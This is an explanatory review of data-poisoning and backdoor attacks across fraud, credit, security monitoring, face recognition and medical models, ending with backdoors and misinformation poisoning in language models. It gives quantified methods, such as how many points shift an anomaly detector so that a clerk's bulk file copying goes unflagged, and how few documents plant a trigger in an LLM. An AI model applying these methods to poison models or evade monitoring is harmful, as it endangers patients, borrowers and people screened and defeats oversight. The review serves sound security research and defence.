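In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, one of whom works for the payments company Worldline, doubt that fraudsters could poison a fraud detection model. They argue that fraudsters generally can't reach the training data, and that a live system handles so many payments each day that even a large group working in parallel would struggle to inject enough to affect training. They consider evasion the more serious threat.

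This is a strong objection to the idea that a gang could shift a bank's model for all its customers. It is weaker against the Italian simulation, where roughly a hundred payments were enough because the attacker only needed to deceive the bank about thirty people. It is not known whether the same attack would work at a bank with millions of customers.

The attacker's resources are another obstacle. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which studies evasion of card-fraud models, notes that earlier attacks assume the attacker has both malware on the victim's device and a collection of similar transactions, which most criminals would find hard or costly to obtain. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that such transactions are hard to collect because banks do not publish their data. Their attacker also had an unusual advantage because both datasets came from the same bank.

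Later work has added little direct evidence about banks. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) write that researchers have largely ignored attacks on card-fraud detection. The most relevant addition is an experiment on slow poisoning by Zhan and colleagues (2024), which Zeng and colleagues describe. An attacker added a few bad examples at each round of retraining, and the error rate was 0.73% after ten rounds and 30% after fifteen. A bank that checked its model only in the early rounds would have seen almost no damage. However, the experiment used artificial data with only two features, so it illustrates how damage can accumulate but does not predict how fast that would happen in a fraud model.

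### Flipped labels in insurance claims

A dishonest claims handler could falsify an insurer's labels directly. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, tested the effect on a million anonymised insurance claims. They trained one random forest on the original labels and another after randomly flipping 5% of them. These are their results:

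| Measure | Original labels | 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught (recall) | 88% | 47% |
| Flagged claims that were fraudulent (precision) | 79% | 38% |
| Genuine claims wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| All claims judged correctly (accuracy) | 97.2% | 74.5% |

Zeng and colleagues cite the fall in recall as evidence that random label flipping can cripple financial models. The original figures cannot all describe the same set of claims, so they need more caution. A model that catches 47% of frauds and wrongly flags 2.8% of genuine claims would have 74.5% accuracy only if about 45% of claims were fraudulent, but the precision figure implies that about 3.5% were.

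The description of the attack is also ambiguous. Kure and colleagues write in one place that they flipped 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels, and in another that they flipped 5% of the fraud labels. The difference is large when fraud is rare. Suppose 20,000 of a million claims are fraudulent. Flipping 5% of the fraud labels hides 1,000 frauds and leaves 19,000 correctly labelled. Flipping 5% of the other labels as well mislabels 49,000 genuine claims as fraud, so that 72% of the claims labelled as fraud are genuine. This could ruin the model's ability to recognise fraud, whereas flipping only the fraud labels would probably do modest harm.

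The result therefore reasonably supports the general point that a small percentage of wrong labels can swamp a rare category, but the drop from 88% to 47% is not a reliable estimate. An insurer would probably notice damage on this scale if it checked the model against claims with reliable labels.

### Backdoors in loan records

A loan applicant could benefit from a backdoor that made the model approve any application carrying the trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested backdoor attacks on several large tables, including one of 589,000 loans with 60 numerical and 8 categorical features.

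Tabular data limits the attacker in ways that a photograph does not. Each column has its own range and meaning, so a normal value for income would be absurd for age. Categories can also exclude one another. For example, an applicant can't be both a tenant and an owner of the same home. An attacker can hide a small square in the corner of a photograph, but a table has no equivalent space, so the trigger has to consist of particular values in particular columns.

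The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a value 10% beyond a column's normal range, which is easy for a model to learn but also easy for a data check to catch. The other set three columns to their most common values. Each value was ordinary, so checking one column at a time would reveal nothing odd, but no clean record had all three together.

The experiments tested the attacks on three neural networks designed for tables, then on XGBoost and one other network. In most tests, the out-of-range trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer nearly 100% of the time with well under 3% of the training records poisoned. The three-value trigger needed up to 3%. XGBoost, which is closer to what financial firms commonly use, was just as vulnerable on the loan data. Results for the other network were less stable, with success rates between 81% and 99% across five runs with 3% of the records poisoned.

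A clean-label version, which puts the trigger only in records that already had the desired outcome, also worked in most tests but needed about twice as much poison on the loan data. In nearly all the tests, accuracy on ordinary records stayed close to its original level. On the loan data, the original accuracy was only 66% to 67%, so a lender would already be used to about a third of the model's predictions being wrong.

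The most effective defence the team tried compared the model's internal responses to different training records and looked for a group that stood out. It separated most poisoned records from clean ones, but it needs the training data, which a lender that buys a finished model may not have. It also mostly failed when the attacker built the trigger from values common among records with the desired outcome.

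The main uncertainty is how an attacker would get the necessary access. Three percent of this table is about 17,700 loans, and loan outcomes come from the lender's own repayment records. An outside contractor who trains the model could poison that many loans, but an ordinary borrower could not. The borrower must also be able to produce the trigger. Pleiter and colleagues chose the trigger columns by their importance to the model, not by whether an applicant controls them. An applicant can choose the loan amount or the stated purpose, but not the figures a credit agency supplies.

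*CatBack* (2025), a later attack on mixed tables, notes that only a few researchers have studied backdoors in this kind of data. Nassiri and colleagues needed much smaller doses against a newer type of model, but they used network traffic data rather than loan data.

### Poisoning that targets a group

An attacker can also try to make a model unfair. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes an early version of this attack, which aims to create or increase a disadvantage for a specific group. The attacker might be a prejudiced employee or someone who wants to expose a lender to discrimination claims.

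The damage may barely show up in overall accuracy. Suppose 500 of a lender's 10,000 applicants belong to a minority, and a poisoned model wrongly refuses 100 more of them than before. Overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but a fifth of the minority applicants lose access to credit.

Researchers measure such effects by comparing groups. Statistical parity difference is the gap between two groups' approval rates, so a lender that approves 60% of one group and 50% of another scores 0.10. Equal opportunity difference is the same gap calculated only among people who would repay. Both measures run from 0, which means no gap, to 1.

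Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, explain how poison can widen these gaps. Their theoretical analysis uses naive Bayes, a simple classifier that scores each possible outcome by multiplying three things:

- how common the outcome is in the training data
- how common the applicant's group is among people with that outcome
- how common each of the applicant's other features is among people with that outcome

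The attacker adds records of people in the advantaged group with the label "approve" and people in the disadvantaged group with the label "refuse". Balancing the two outcomes makes the first factor equal for both outcomes. Filling in the other features at random gradually makes the third factor equal too, which leaves only group membership to decide the case.

For example, suppose 400 of 1,000 approved applicants and 600 of 1,000 refused applicants belong to the disadvantaged group. Refused applicants are then 1.5 times as likely as approved ones to belong to it. If the attacker adds 200 approvals from the other group and 200 refusals from the disadvantaged group, the shares become 400 of 1,200 and 800 of 1,200, and the ratio rises to 2. Chan and Tong prove that with enough poison, the classifier's decisions depend only on the applicant's group.

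A lender would notice a model that extreme, so the practical attack uses a limited amount of poison. The attacker trains a stand-in model, finds people whose predicted outcome does not match the attacker's prejudice, and adds similar records with the outcome reversed. In tests on standard public datasets, this attack often produced much larger gaps than earlier attacks, with a similar or slightly greater loss of accuracy. The tested classifiers take group membership as an input. A lender barred from using sex or ethnicity would not supply it, although other features, such as a postcode, can partly reveal it.

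Models trained with fairness constraints can still be poisoned. In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, Van, Du and colleagues (2021) designed attacks on such models that can be aimed at accuracy, fairness or both.

The danger is greater when lenders use federated learning, because none of them can inspect the others' data. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack by Kasyap and colleagues in which one dishonest partner increased the gap between groups by up to 90%. Defences that check for a drop in accuracy miss this partner because its updates are accurate overall.

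Their own defence reduces the influence of partners whose models are unfair. Each partner reports its equal opportunity difference, and the server subtracts it from a constant slightly above 1 to get the partner's raw weight. If three lenders report differences of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and the constant is 1.01, their raw weights are 0.91, 0.91 and 0.21, so the third lender's share of the joint model falls from a third to about 10%. On a public set of Taiwanese credit records, the method cut a stealthy attacker's weight by 41% to 54% compared with a control.

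The method's weakness is that it relies on every partner to report its own gap honestly. A lender willing to poison the model also has a reason to lie about its gap, and Trivedi and colleagues leave that problem unsolved. The method also gives no protection if the honest lenders' models are already unfair, because the attacker then doesn't stand out. The team acknowledges that an older method, FairTrade, had contained the earlier attack well, and that it did not compare its own method with FairTrade.

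### Guilty cases passed and innocent people flagged

Experiments on fraud and credit have concentrated on false negatives, probably because that is where the money is.

| Study | Fraudulent or risky case passed | Innocent or creditworthy person flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Paladini and colleagues | Yes, the purpose of the attack | Only as a side effect of the defence |
| Kure and colleagues | Yes, but the figures conflict | Yes, but the figures conflict |
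| Pleiter and colleagues | Yes, in the loan scenario they describe | Not examined separately |
| Chan and Tong | Yes, for the advantaged group | Yes, for the disadvantaged group |
| Trivedi and colleagues | Not measured separately | Yes, as a gap between groups |

None of these studies tried to make a bank flag one particular honest customer. This should be possible in principle, since someone who plants a backdoor can choose "refuse" as easily as "approve", and the 2008 spam experiment did something similar to a competitor's bid. A fraudster who can only send payments would find it harder, because the bank decides which payments to label as fraud. The nearest evidence comes from the Italian team's defence, which trained the models on genuine-looking payments labelled as fraud. The models then stopped more honest customers.

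Lunghi and colleagues mention that an attacker may also cause false positives to disrupt a service by making it block legitimate use. A bank would notice this quickly, because customers complain about blocked payments. Wrongly refused borrowers are less likely to expose an attack, because the lender never finds out whether they would have repaid, so its records can't show that the refusal was wrong.

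## What can poisoning do to security monitoring and screening?

Security teams often use anomaly detectors, and an attacker can poison one by slowly changing what it treats as normal. The fraud experiments suggested that patient attackers do better, but did not show how much data such an attack takes. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated the amount for one simple detector.

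### How far can an attacker move "normal"?

The detector represents each event, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space. It averages a window of n points to get a centre and flags any new point more than a distance r from that centre. Each point it accepts enters the average. The attacker wants one particular attack to go unflagged. They know how the detector works and can send new data but can't edit old data.

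The attacker's best strategy is to send points at the edge of the permitted zone, in the direction of the planned attack. Each point lies one radius, r, from the centre and makes up 1/n of the average over a window of n points, so it moves the centre by r/n. The permitted zone moves with the centre, and the attacker repeats the step. Moving the centre by D radii therefore takes nD points. With a window of 1,000 points, an attack that starts three radii outside the permitted zone needs 3,000 points.

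If the detector keeps all its history, each new point moves the centre less than the one before. The first moves it by about r/n, and in the same example the thousandth moves it about half as far. After i points the centre has moved at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to move it D radii, or about 19,100 in the example.

| Distance of the attack outside the permitted zone | Points needed, window of 1,000 | Points needed, all history kept | Share of data needed if innocent data keeps arriving |
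|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | 197 | 15% |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,718 | 50% |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,086 | 75% |

The two middle columns assume that the attacker sends all the new data. Usually innocent data arrives as well and pulls the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share v of the data, each attack point pushes the centre out by r/n. Once the centre has moved D radii, each innocent point pulls it back by an average of Dr/n. These effects balance when v = (1 − v)D, so the average shift can never exceed v/(1 − v) radii. An attacker with 5% of the data can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average, however long they continue. The last column solves this formula for v to give the share an attacker needs for a given shift.

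The figure of nD is exact if the software discards the current average at each update, and holds on average if it discards a random old point. Kloft and Laskov consider discarding the oldest point equally insecure. The limit of v/(1 − v) assumes that innocent behaviour does not drift and that the detector accepts all innocent data even after the permitted zone has moved. Kloft and Laskov call the second assumption artificial and drop it in a later version, in which the owner stops updating the detector and restores a safe copy if false alarms exceed a set rate. With that rate at 0.5%, the limit for an attacker with 5% of the data rises slightly, to 0.058 radii.

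They also tested the theory on real web traffic and 20 kinds of attack on servers. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the permitted zone. As the first row of the table shows, keeping all history barely helps at such short distances. The attacker's share of the traffic mattered much more, and the attacks needed a share of between about 5.5% and 15%. The theory predicted that one attack would need at least 15.2%, and in simulation that attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

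The same arithmetic applies to staff monitoring. Suppose a detector tracks how many files a clerk opens each day. The average is 100, the detector flags any day that differs from it by more than 50, and the window is 60 working days. A clerk who wants to copy 300 files in a day without an alert must raise the average by 150, or three radii, which takes 180 working days of opening slightly more files each time. If the employer instead builds one profile from 20 clerks, each supplies 5% of the data, and one dishonest clerk can raise the average by fewer than three files. A personal profile is easier to poison because the person being monitored supplies all the data. Capping any one source's share of training data follows the same logic. However, a shared profile fits each clerk less well, so it is likely to cause more false alarms or need a wider permitted range.

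Moving the permitted zone to hide one employee can also harm others. As the zone shifts towards the attacker, innocent people on the other side may fall outside it and trigger alerts.

Some intrusion detectors that retrain continually keep old examples and reuse them at each update so that they can still recognize earlier attacks. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a falsified example in this store affects every later update. For industrial plants, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that poisoning has received much less direct study than evasion. The existing work concentrates on detectors that update while running and covers bad data in the initial training set less.

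### Intrusion detectors and the attacker's access

Other intrusion detectors are classifiers that learn from traffic labelled as harmless or malicious. In network-traffic experiments by Nassiri and colleagues, a backdoor planted with only ten poisoned rows out of 2,000 worked about 96% of the time on the model TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% of the time on TabICL. Falsifying labels without adding a trigger was much less effective. With 20% of the labels corrupted, TabPFN-2.5 was still right 98.9% of the time and TabICL 88.2%, and the attacker gained no reliable way to get chosen traffic through.

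By contrast, the attacker who could only choose among genuine, correctly labelled rows did no systematic damage, even to predictions on the hardest cases. This suggests that how freely an attacker can alter data can matter more than how much of it they control. A supplier who can write both features and labels is more dangerous than an employee who can only choose which verified records to include.

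The two attacks had different aims, though, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of access. The row-selection attack was designed to lower accuracy and had no trigger. Nassiri and colleagues also tested only one way of choosing rows, and they warn against applying the result to other selection methods.

Even less poison may be enough to backdoor a conventionally trained detector. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, trained a neural network on a public set of network traffic that included botnets, password guessing and attempts to overload servers. They planted effective backdoors by altering as little as one training record in 100,000, with almost no change in ordinary performance. Triggers based on timing, such as the total gap between packets, worked best, while those based on packets per second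 needed much more poison.

Some of this success may not come from the poison. In one poisoned model, changing a single feature that nobody had poisoned could make at least 80% of malicious traffic look harmless. An attacker who can use this kind of evasion has less need for a backdoor.

### Malware and spam filters

Antivirus companies collect files from outside sources and regularly retrain their models on them, so attackers can get their own files into the training data. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) altered malicious Windows programs without breaking them and added them to a detector's training data. The light version of the attack added only a few entries to the list of outside functions that a program uses. The heavy version also inserted blocks of material from harmless programs.

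| Poison in the training data | Malware caught | Harmless files wrongly flagged | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.60 |
| Light alterations, 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.79 |
| Heavy alterations, 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.70 |

The light version did the most damage, raising the number of missed programs from 53 to 140 in every 1,000. But the poisoned model wrongly flagged fewer harmless files, and its ability to rank malicious files above harmless ones barely changed. This suggests that much of the damage came from the higher threshold, and that a defender who noticed the change could probably recover much of the loss by lowering it. The detector's performance stayed stable when the altered programs entered the training set with the correct label instead of "harmless".

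As a defence, Dolejš and colleagues built an ensemble filter, a group of three models that check each file before training. One uses the distribution of bytes, one the text and libraries in the file, and one its structure. A file enters the training set only if all three agree on it. The full filter stopped 95.6% of the heavily altered programs, but the structural model alone stopped 94.2%, so the other two added little. The full filter kept 84.5% of the clean data, so about one clean file in six needed another check or was left out of training.

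The 95.6% figure is for the version that did little harm. Dolejš and colleagues write that the structural model also detects the light version well, but give no rate. The experiment used 12,500 files and one round of poisoning, whereas a real attacker could adapt over many rounds.

Poisoning can work even when the training labels are correct. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020), Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues added three extra sections to many harmless programs, which still worked and were still correctly labeled harmless. The detector learned to associate these sections with safe files. They then added the same sections to one malicious program, and the detector classified it as harmless. To hide that program completely, they had to poison an average of 7.5% of the training data for a neural network and 8.7% for a model built from decision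 trees. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases.

The training set had 600,000 files, so the attacker needed roughly 45,000 to 52,000 poisoned files, and Shapira and colleagues expect a real attack to need a few million. Hiding a whole family of related malware took less poison. At 1% poisoning, detection of the chosen family fell from 95% to 47%, but overall accuracy also fell, from 98% to 95%, and a defender who tested each family separately would notice the problem.

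The security company Kaspersky attacked its own spam filter to get one chosen innocent party flagged, which none of the fraud experiments tried. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes an imaginary attacker who wants the filter to quarantine a rival company's email. The attacker sends obvious spam with technical headers that imitate the rival's. The anti-spam system correctly labels these messages as spam, and the next model learns to associate the rival's headers with spam.

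This attack worked once about 5% of the training data was poisoned, so an attacker would have to send five million messages if the model trained on 100 million. Using a date in the message's identification code as a trigger reduced the requirement to 0.1%, or 100,000 messages. The filter would then quarantine the rival's mail on that date. Standard accuracy measures hardly changed in either case. When Kaspersky set the date a year ahead, its tests before release showed nothing unusual.

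The harm in this example is limited because the filter only holds messages for a later check and delivers them if it finds no new signs of spam. The same design would do more harm in a system that blocks people or payments outright.

### Face recognition

Researchers have studied backdoors in face recognition since at least 2017, when *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* described an office that replaces staff badges with a face scanner. A backdoor could make the scanner mistake an intruder for an employee with access to most rooms. Many early attacks targeted models that choose from a fixed list of people seen in training, but practical systems are usually "open-set", meaning they compare faces the model has never seen. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that the older attacks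 performed poorly on these systems. Their own attack also changed the training procedure, which requires much deeper access.

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, then showed that poisoned data alone can be enough. They tested complete systems made of several parts:

- A detector finds the face and the position of the eyes, nose and mouth, which the system uses to straighten the picture.
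- A liveness check decides whether it is a real person or a photograph.
- An extractor turns the face into a list of 512 numbers.
- A matcher compares two such lists and declares a match if they are close enough.

In the main attack, an accomplice registers with the system while wearing a pattern. Anyone who later wears the same pattern can then pass as the accomplice. The attacker needs a backdoor in only one of the first three parts (the detector, the liveness check and the extractor), but the pattern has to get through all of them. In one system, a poisoned detector misplaced the facial features, which produced tilted pictures. The detector found 97.4% of the faces with the pattern, the liveness check accepted 97.6% of those, and the extractor matched 98.3% of the resulting pairs of different people. Together, these rates give an overall success rate of 93.4%.

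Poisoning the extractor, the part that identifies people, was less effective. With a small square as the pattern, the poisoned extractor matched 97.8% of pairs. But the unpoisoned liveness check let through only about a fifth of the faces, so the attack succeeded 19.8% of the time. Testing one part alone can therefore greatly overstate the danger. Using a faint wave across the whole face instead raised the attack's success rate to 71.3%. The extractor still learned the backdoor when 0.05% of the training images were poisoned, but not when 0.01% were.

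Le Roux and colleagues trained an extractor to respond to a beige sticky note and, over two days, photographed ten people holding one. The attack succeeded about 70% of the time with pictures from the same day, but only about 20% with pictures from different days. The lower figure is more relevant to a door or border gate, where people usually register long before they return. A printed pattern aimed at the detector worked more than 95% of the time.

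*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) questions whether outsiders could carry out such attacks, because they often don't know which system they face and cannot change its training data. This is a good objection to attacks by strangers, but it does not apply to a dishonest supplier. The paper also proposes an attack that does not change the model, in which an accomplice registers while wearing a specially designed mask. Le Roux and colleagues tried this on the system described above, and it succeeded 23.6% of the time, slightly more often than the poisoned extractor with a small square. Both methods need an accomplice to register with the pattern visible, so they should be much harder where staff supervise the photograph.

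Some face recognition systems also update a person's stored face after each successful login, to keep up with ageing or a new beard. An attacker can exploit this much as they would the moving average in an anomaly detector. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) studied an attacker who has a photograph of the victim and access to the victim's device. The attacker presents a series of altered appearances, each slightly closer to their own, until the device accepts their real face. This worked in more than 70% of cases, with fewer than ten attempts, when the attacker knew the recognition model, and in about 15% when they didn't. The victim can still log in and has no reason to suspect anything. A check for updates that keep moving in the same direction caught over 99% of attacks after two false samples.

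### Watch lists and border risk scores

The face experiments by Le Roux and Lovisotto concern people who want the system to recognise them as somebody else. Neither team tested whether poisoning could help someone on a police watch list go unrecognised. Le Roux and colleagues mention backdoors that make objects disappear from a general object detector's results, so a similar attack on faces is plausible. A wanted person can also try an ordinary mask, which requires no poisoning.

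Causing a false match with an innocent person on the list looks harder. The most successful attacks need the person on file to have registered with the trigger, and police photographs are unlikely to include it. Le Roux and colleagues also tried to train a pattern that would match many people who had registered normally. When they tested the extractor on its own, this never worked more than 15.2% of the time. (Lists that match names, whose errors have reached people's credit reports, are a different problem.)

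Of these experiments, the ones on loan records and network traffic are closest to border risk scoring, since they also use tables of features. They show that a backdoor in such a model is technically possible, but not that a traveller could control the features that trigger it or that anyone could reach the training data. The EU judgment on passenger records rules out self-learning systems, which also limits gradual poisoning.

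### From an alert to a dismissal, search or refusal of entry

The effect of a false alert depends on what the person reviewing it can check. In a workplace investigation, the detector only flags an employee's behaviour as unusual, while the system logs show what the employee did. If the detector is poisoned but the logs are accurate, the attacker can influence who is investigated but cannot create records of downloads that never happened. An employee could still be unfairly dismissed, for example for taking a shortcut that the whole team takes, if nobody looks at the others. If the poisoned detector fails to flag the real thief, investigators may treat the lack of an alert as evidence of innocence and concentrate on colleagues it did flag.

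A police officer acting on a face match can compare the person with the photograph and ask for identification. This may reveal a false match, but only after the stop. If the officer searches the person first, anything found may lead to a separate charge even though the match was wrong.

A border risk score is harder to check because the officer has no photograph or log to compare it with. The officer can question the traveller or search their luggage, but finding nothing does not prove that the score was wrong. If the traveller gives confused answers, the officer may record those as the reason for refusing entry and leave out the score. The traveller then has to challenge the officer's account of the interview, and may never learn that a risk score led to the interview.

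As in banking, both kinds of error can enter the next model's training data, for example if an agency counts every unsearched traveller as harmless and everyone refused entry as a confirmed risk.

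## What can poisoning do to medical models?

A radiologist can look at the same scan as the model, which gives medicine a check that border screening lacks. The check is weaker when the software decides which scans the radiologist sees first, or when a busy doctor accepts its answer without checking it. Most experiments on poisoned medical models test the software without a doctor.

### Backdoors in X-ray models

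In *Explainability Matters* (2021), Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues ran an early poisoning test on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. They blackened a few pixels in some training images and relabelled those images as showing one chosen disease and no others. They suggest that a practitioner might want such a backdoor to claim higher payments for false diagnoses.

The main measure was AUROC, roughly the probability that a model gives a higher score to an image with a disease than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.0. When the trigger was a black three-by-three-pixel square, the model reproduced the attacker's labels on marked images with an AUROC of up to 1.00. On clean images it reached 0.85, about the same as an unpoisoned model. The backdoor also hid real diseases, since the model's AUROC for the diseases patients in the marked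 images actually had was at most 0.70.

This attack is now mainly of historical interest because it needed so much poisoned data. Nwadike and colleagues put the trigger in 40% of the training images, which means tens of thousands of X-rays in a set of this size. At its peak, the poisoned model gave the chosen disease a score of at least 0.9 in 99.8% of marked X-rays from patients who didn't have it, but an unpoisoned model reached 27% on the same measure.

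The team also produced heat maps showing which parts of an image most influenced the model. On a marked X-ray, the highlighted area moved from the lungs to the trigger near the breastbone, which could prompt a radiologist to question the result. The team did not test a trigger placed where disease might plausibly appear. Lee (2025), in *Gradual poisoning of a chest x-ray convolutional neural network*, also combined poisoning with methods for explaining a model's output.

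Later attacks use less obvious triggers. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) describes one by Feng and colleagues that hides the trigger in an image's frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns in the picture, instead of in one corner. Feng's team tested it on three sets of medical images. According to the same paper, medical backdoors are an established research subject, but hospital security teams have few ready-made tools for finding them.

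Attackers can also target hospitals that adapt a general-purpose medical model instead of training their own. *BAPLe++* (2026) studies poisoned "prompts", here meaning small trained add-ons that fit a general model to a particular task. A dishonest contractor could train one on a hospital's clean data, or an attacker could publish one for hospitals to download. The general model stays unchanged, so a hospital could verify that its copy is genuine and still run a poisoned system.

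### Shared training between hospitals

Many diseases are too rare for one hospital to collect enough examples, so hospitals train models together. If they pool their images, one hospital's poisoned images are hard to spot in the combined set. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, give the example of 50 hospitals that contribute 20,000 samples each. If one hospital includes 250 poisoned samples, they make up 0.025% of the pool but about 1.25% of that hospital's samples. A check at that hospital before pooling would therefore be looking for a poisoned share fifty times larger.

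In federated learning, the hospitals share only parameter updates. If 20 hospitals take part and the central server weights their updates equally, one dishonest hospital supplies only 5% of the average. It can exaggerate its update to compensate, and all 20 hospitals receive the resulting model. The server can limit the size of updates, but Abtahi and colleagues note that an attacker can keep a malicious update within the normal range. They imagine a shared pathology model that learns to misclassify rare cancers at every participating hospital.

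Sharing a model also makes second opinions less independent. A patient who takes a scan to another hospital in the group may get the same wrong answer from the same software.

Abtahi and colleagues extend the argument to the European Health Data Space, an EU system for sharing health data across borders. They suggest that three to five compromised member states out of 27 could poison a jointly trained model, but cite no experiment for those numbers. A backdoor also tends to fade if the attacker stops taking part, as NIST noted about federated learning in general.

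### Language models that give medical advice

Hospitals also use large language models to write clinical notes and suggest diagnoses or treatments. These models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it from the open internet. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of such text. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (words and parts of words) with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors.

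According to the article, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, about 2,000 false articles on vaccines led to a modest 4.8% increase in harmful content. They made up one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, a percentage that makes the attack sound smaller than it was. The false articles cost $5 to generate.

The supplement to Alber and colleagues' article describes tests on models with 1.3 billion or 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers gave the models short openings, such as the name of a vaccine followed by "safety", let them continue the text, and judged hundreds of passages by hand. The tests therefore measured how often a small model writes something harmful when it continues a text. They did not involve a finished medical assistant or a doctor who might act on its advice.

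The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, including multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Alber and colleagues also checked the models' output against a database of medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and the other figures they report imply that about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

Inserting a false fact into a model can also affect its answers on related subjects. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted the claim that aspirin treats cancer, and the model then mentioned cancer-related topics such as chemotherapy more often.

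Poisoning can have much larger effects during fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on hospital patient notes paired with either normal or harmful advice. The table shows how often one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, made each recommendation.

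| Recommendation | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

Poisoning barely changed medical exam scores. On one set of licensing questions, the model poisoned against vaccination scored 78.9% and the clean model scored 81.9%. But the team had trained the poisoned models in this comparison entirely on harmful examples, and they found that the attack needed a substantial amount of poisoned data. The harmful advice also appeared on ordinary patient notes, so a hospital that asked the model about vaccination would probably notice the problem despite the normal exam scores.

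Yang and colleagues got similar results without poisoning the model. When they gave the original GPT-4o malicious instructions, its vaccination recommendations fell from 88% to 6%. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this kind of attack as often more pressing than poisoning for tools that look up documents or act on their own, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or clinical note that the model reads.

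### Are a few hundred poisoned samples enough?

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise medical AI, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. They add that success depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data. If so, a larger dataset doesn't protect a hospital, and one employee could poison a model trained on millions of scans.

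The best evidence for this comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

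The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

People who cite this result often leave out its limits. In the main experiment, 100 poisoned documents were not enough to create a backdoor. In another test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not check whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally apply before release. They also write that more complex behaviour may need more poisoned data.

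*SilentCall* (2026) describes a later experiment with 161 attempts to plant a backdoor in a language model that operates other software. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no attempt with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data. This suggests that the earlier figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour and is not a general threshold.

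The evidence for image classifiers is much weaker. Abtahi and colleagues write that 200 to 400 poisoned images are enough to compromise a model, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million, and cite a general 2019 paper on image backdoors. For vision transformers, a newer type of image model introduced in 2020, they cite a paper from 2018.

They also cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), whose results fit the claim poorly. The team poisoned 1% of the images in sets of different sizes. If only the number of poisoned images mattered, the attacks should have worked better on larger sets, where 1% is more images, but there was no consistent trend. The experiment shows that a percentage alone is a poor measure of an attack, but not that the number alone is a good one.

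Many of the attacks in that comparison also failed with several hundred poisoned images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models from scratch on small photographs, five of the six attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time with 500 poisoned images, and the sixth succeeded 26% of the time. On another set, with 250 poisoned images, three attacks never worked and the best succeeded 44% of the time. All six were clean-label attacks with barely visible changes, which are harder to carry out than attacks that falsify labels, so a hospital employee who can relabel scans might need fewer images.

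Mathematical proofs exist only for simpler models. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample*, proved that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear models and two-layer neural networks, whereas the X-ray model that Nwadike and colleagues attacked has 287 layers.

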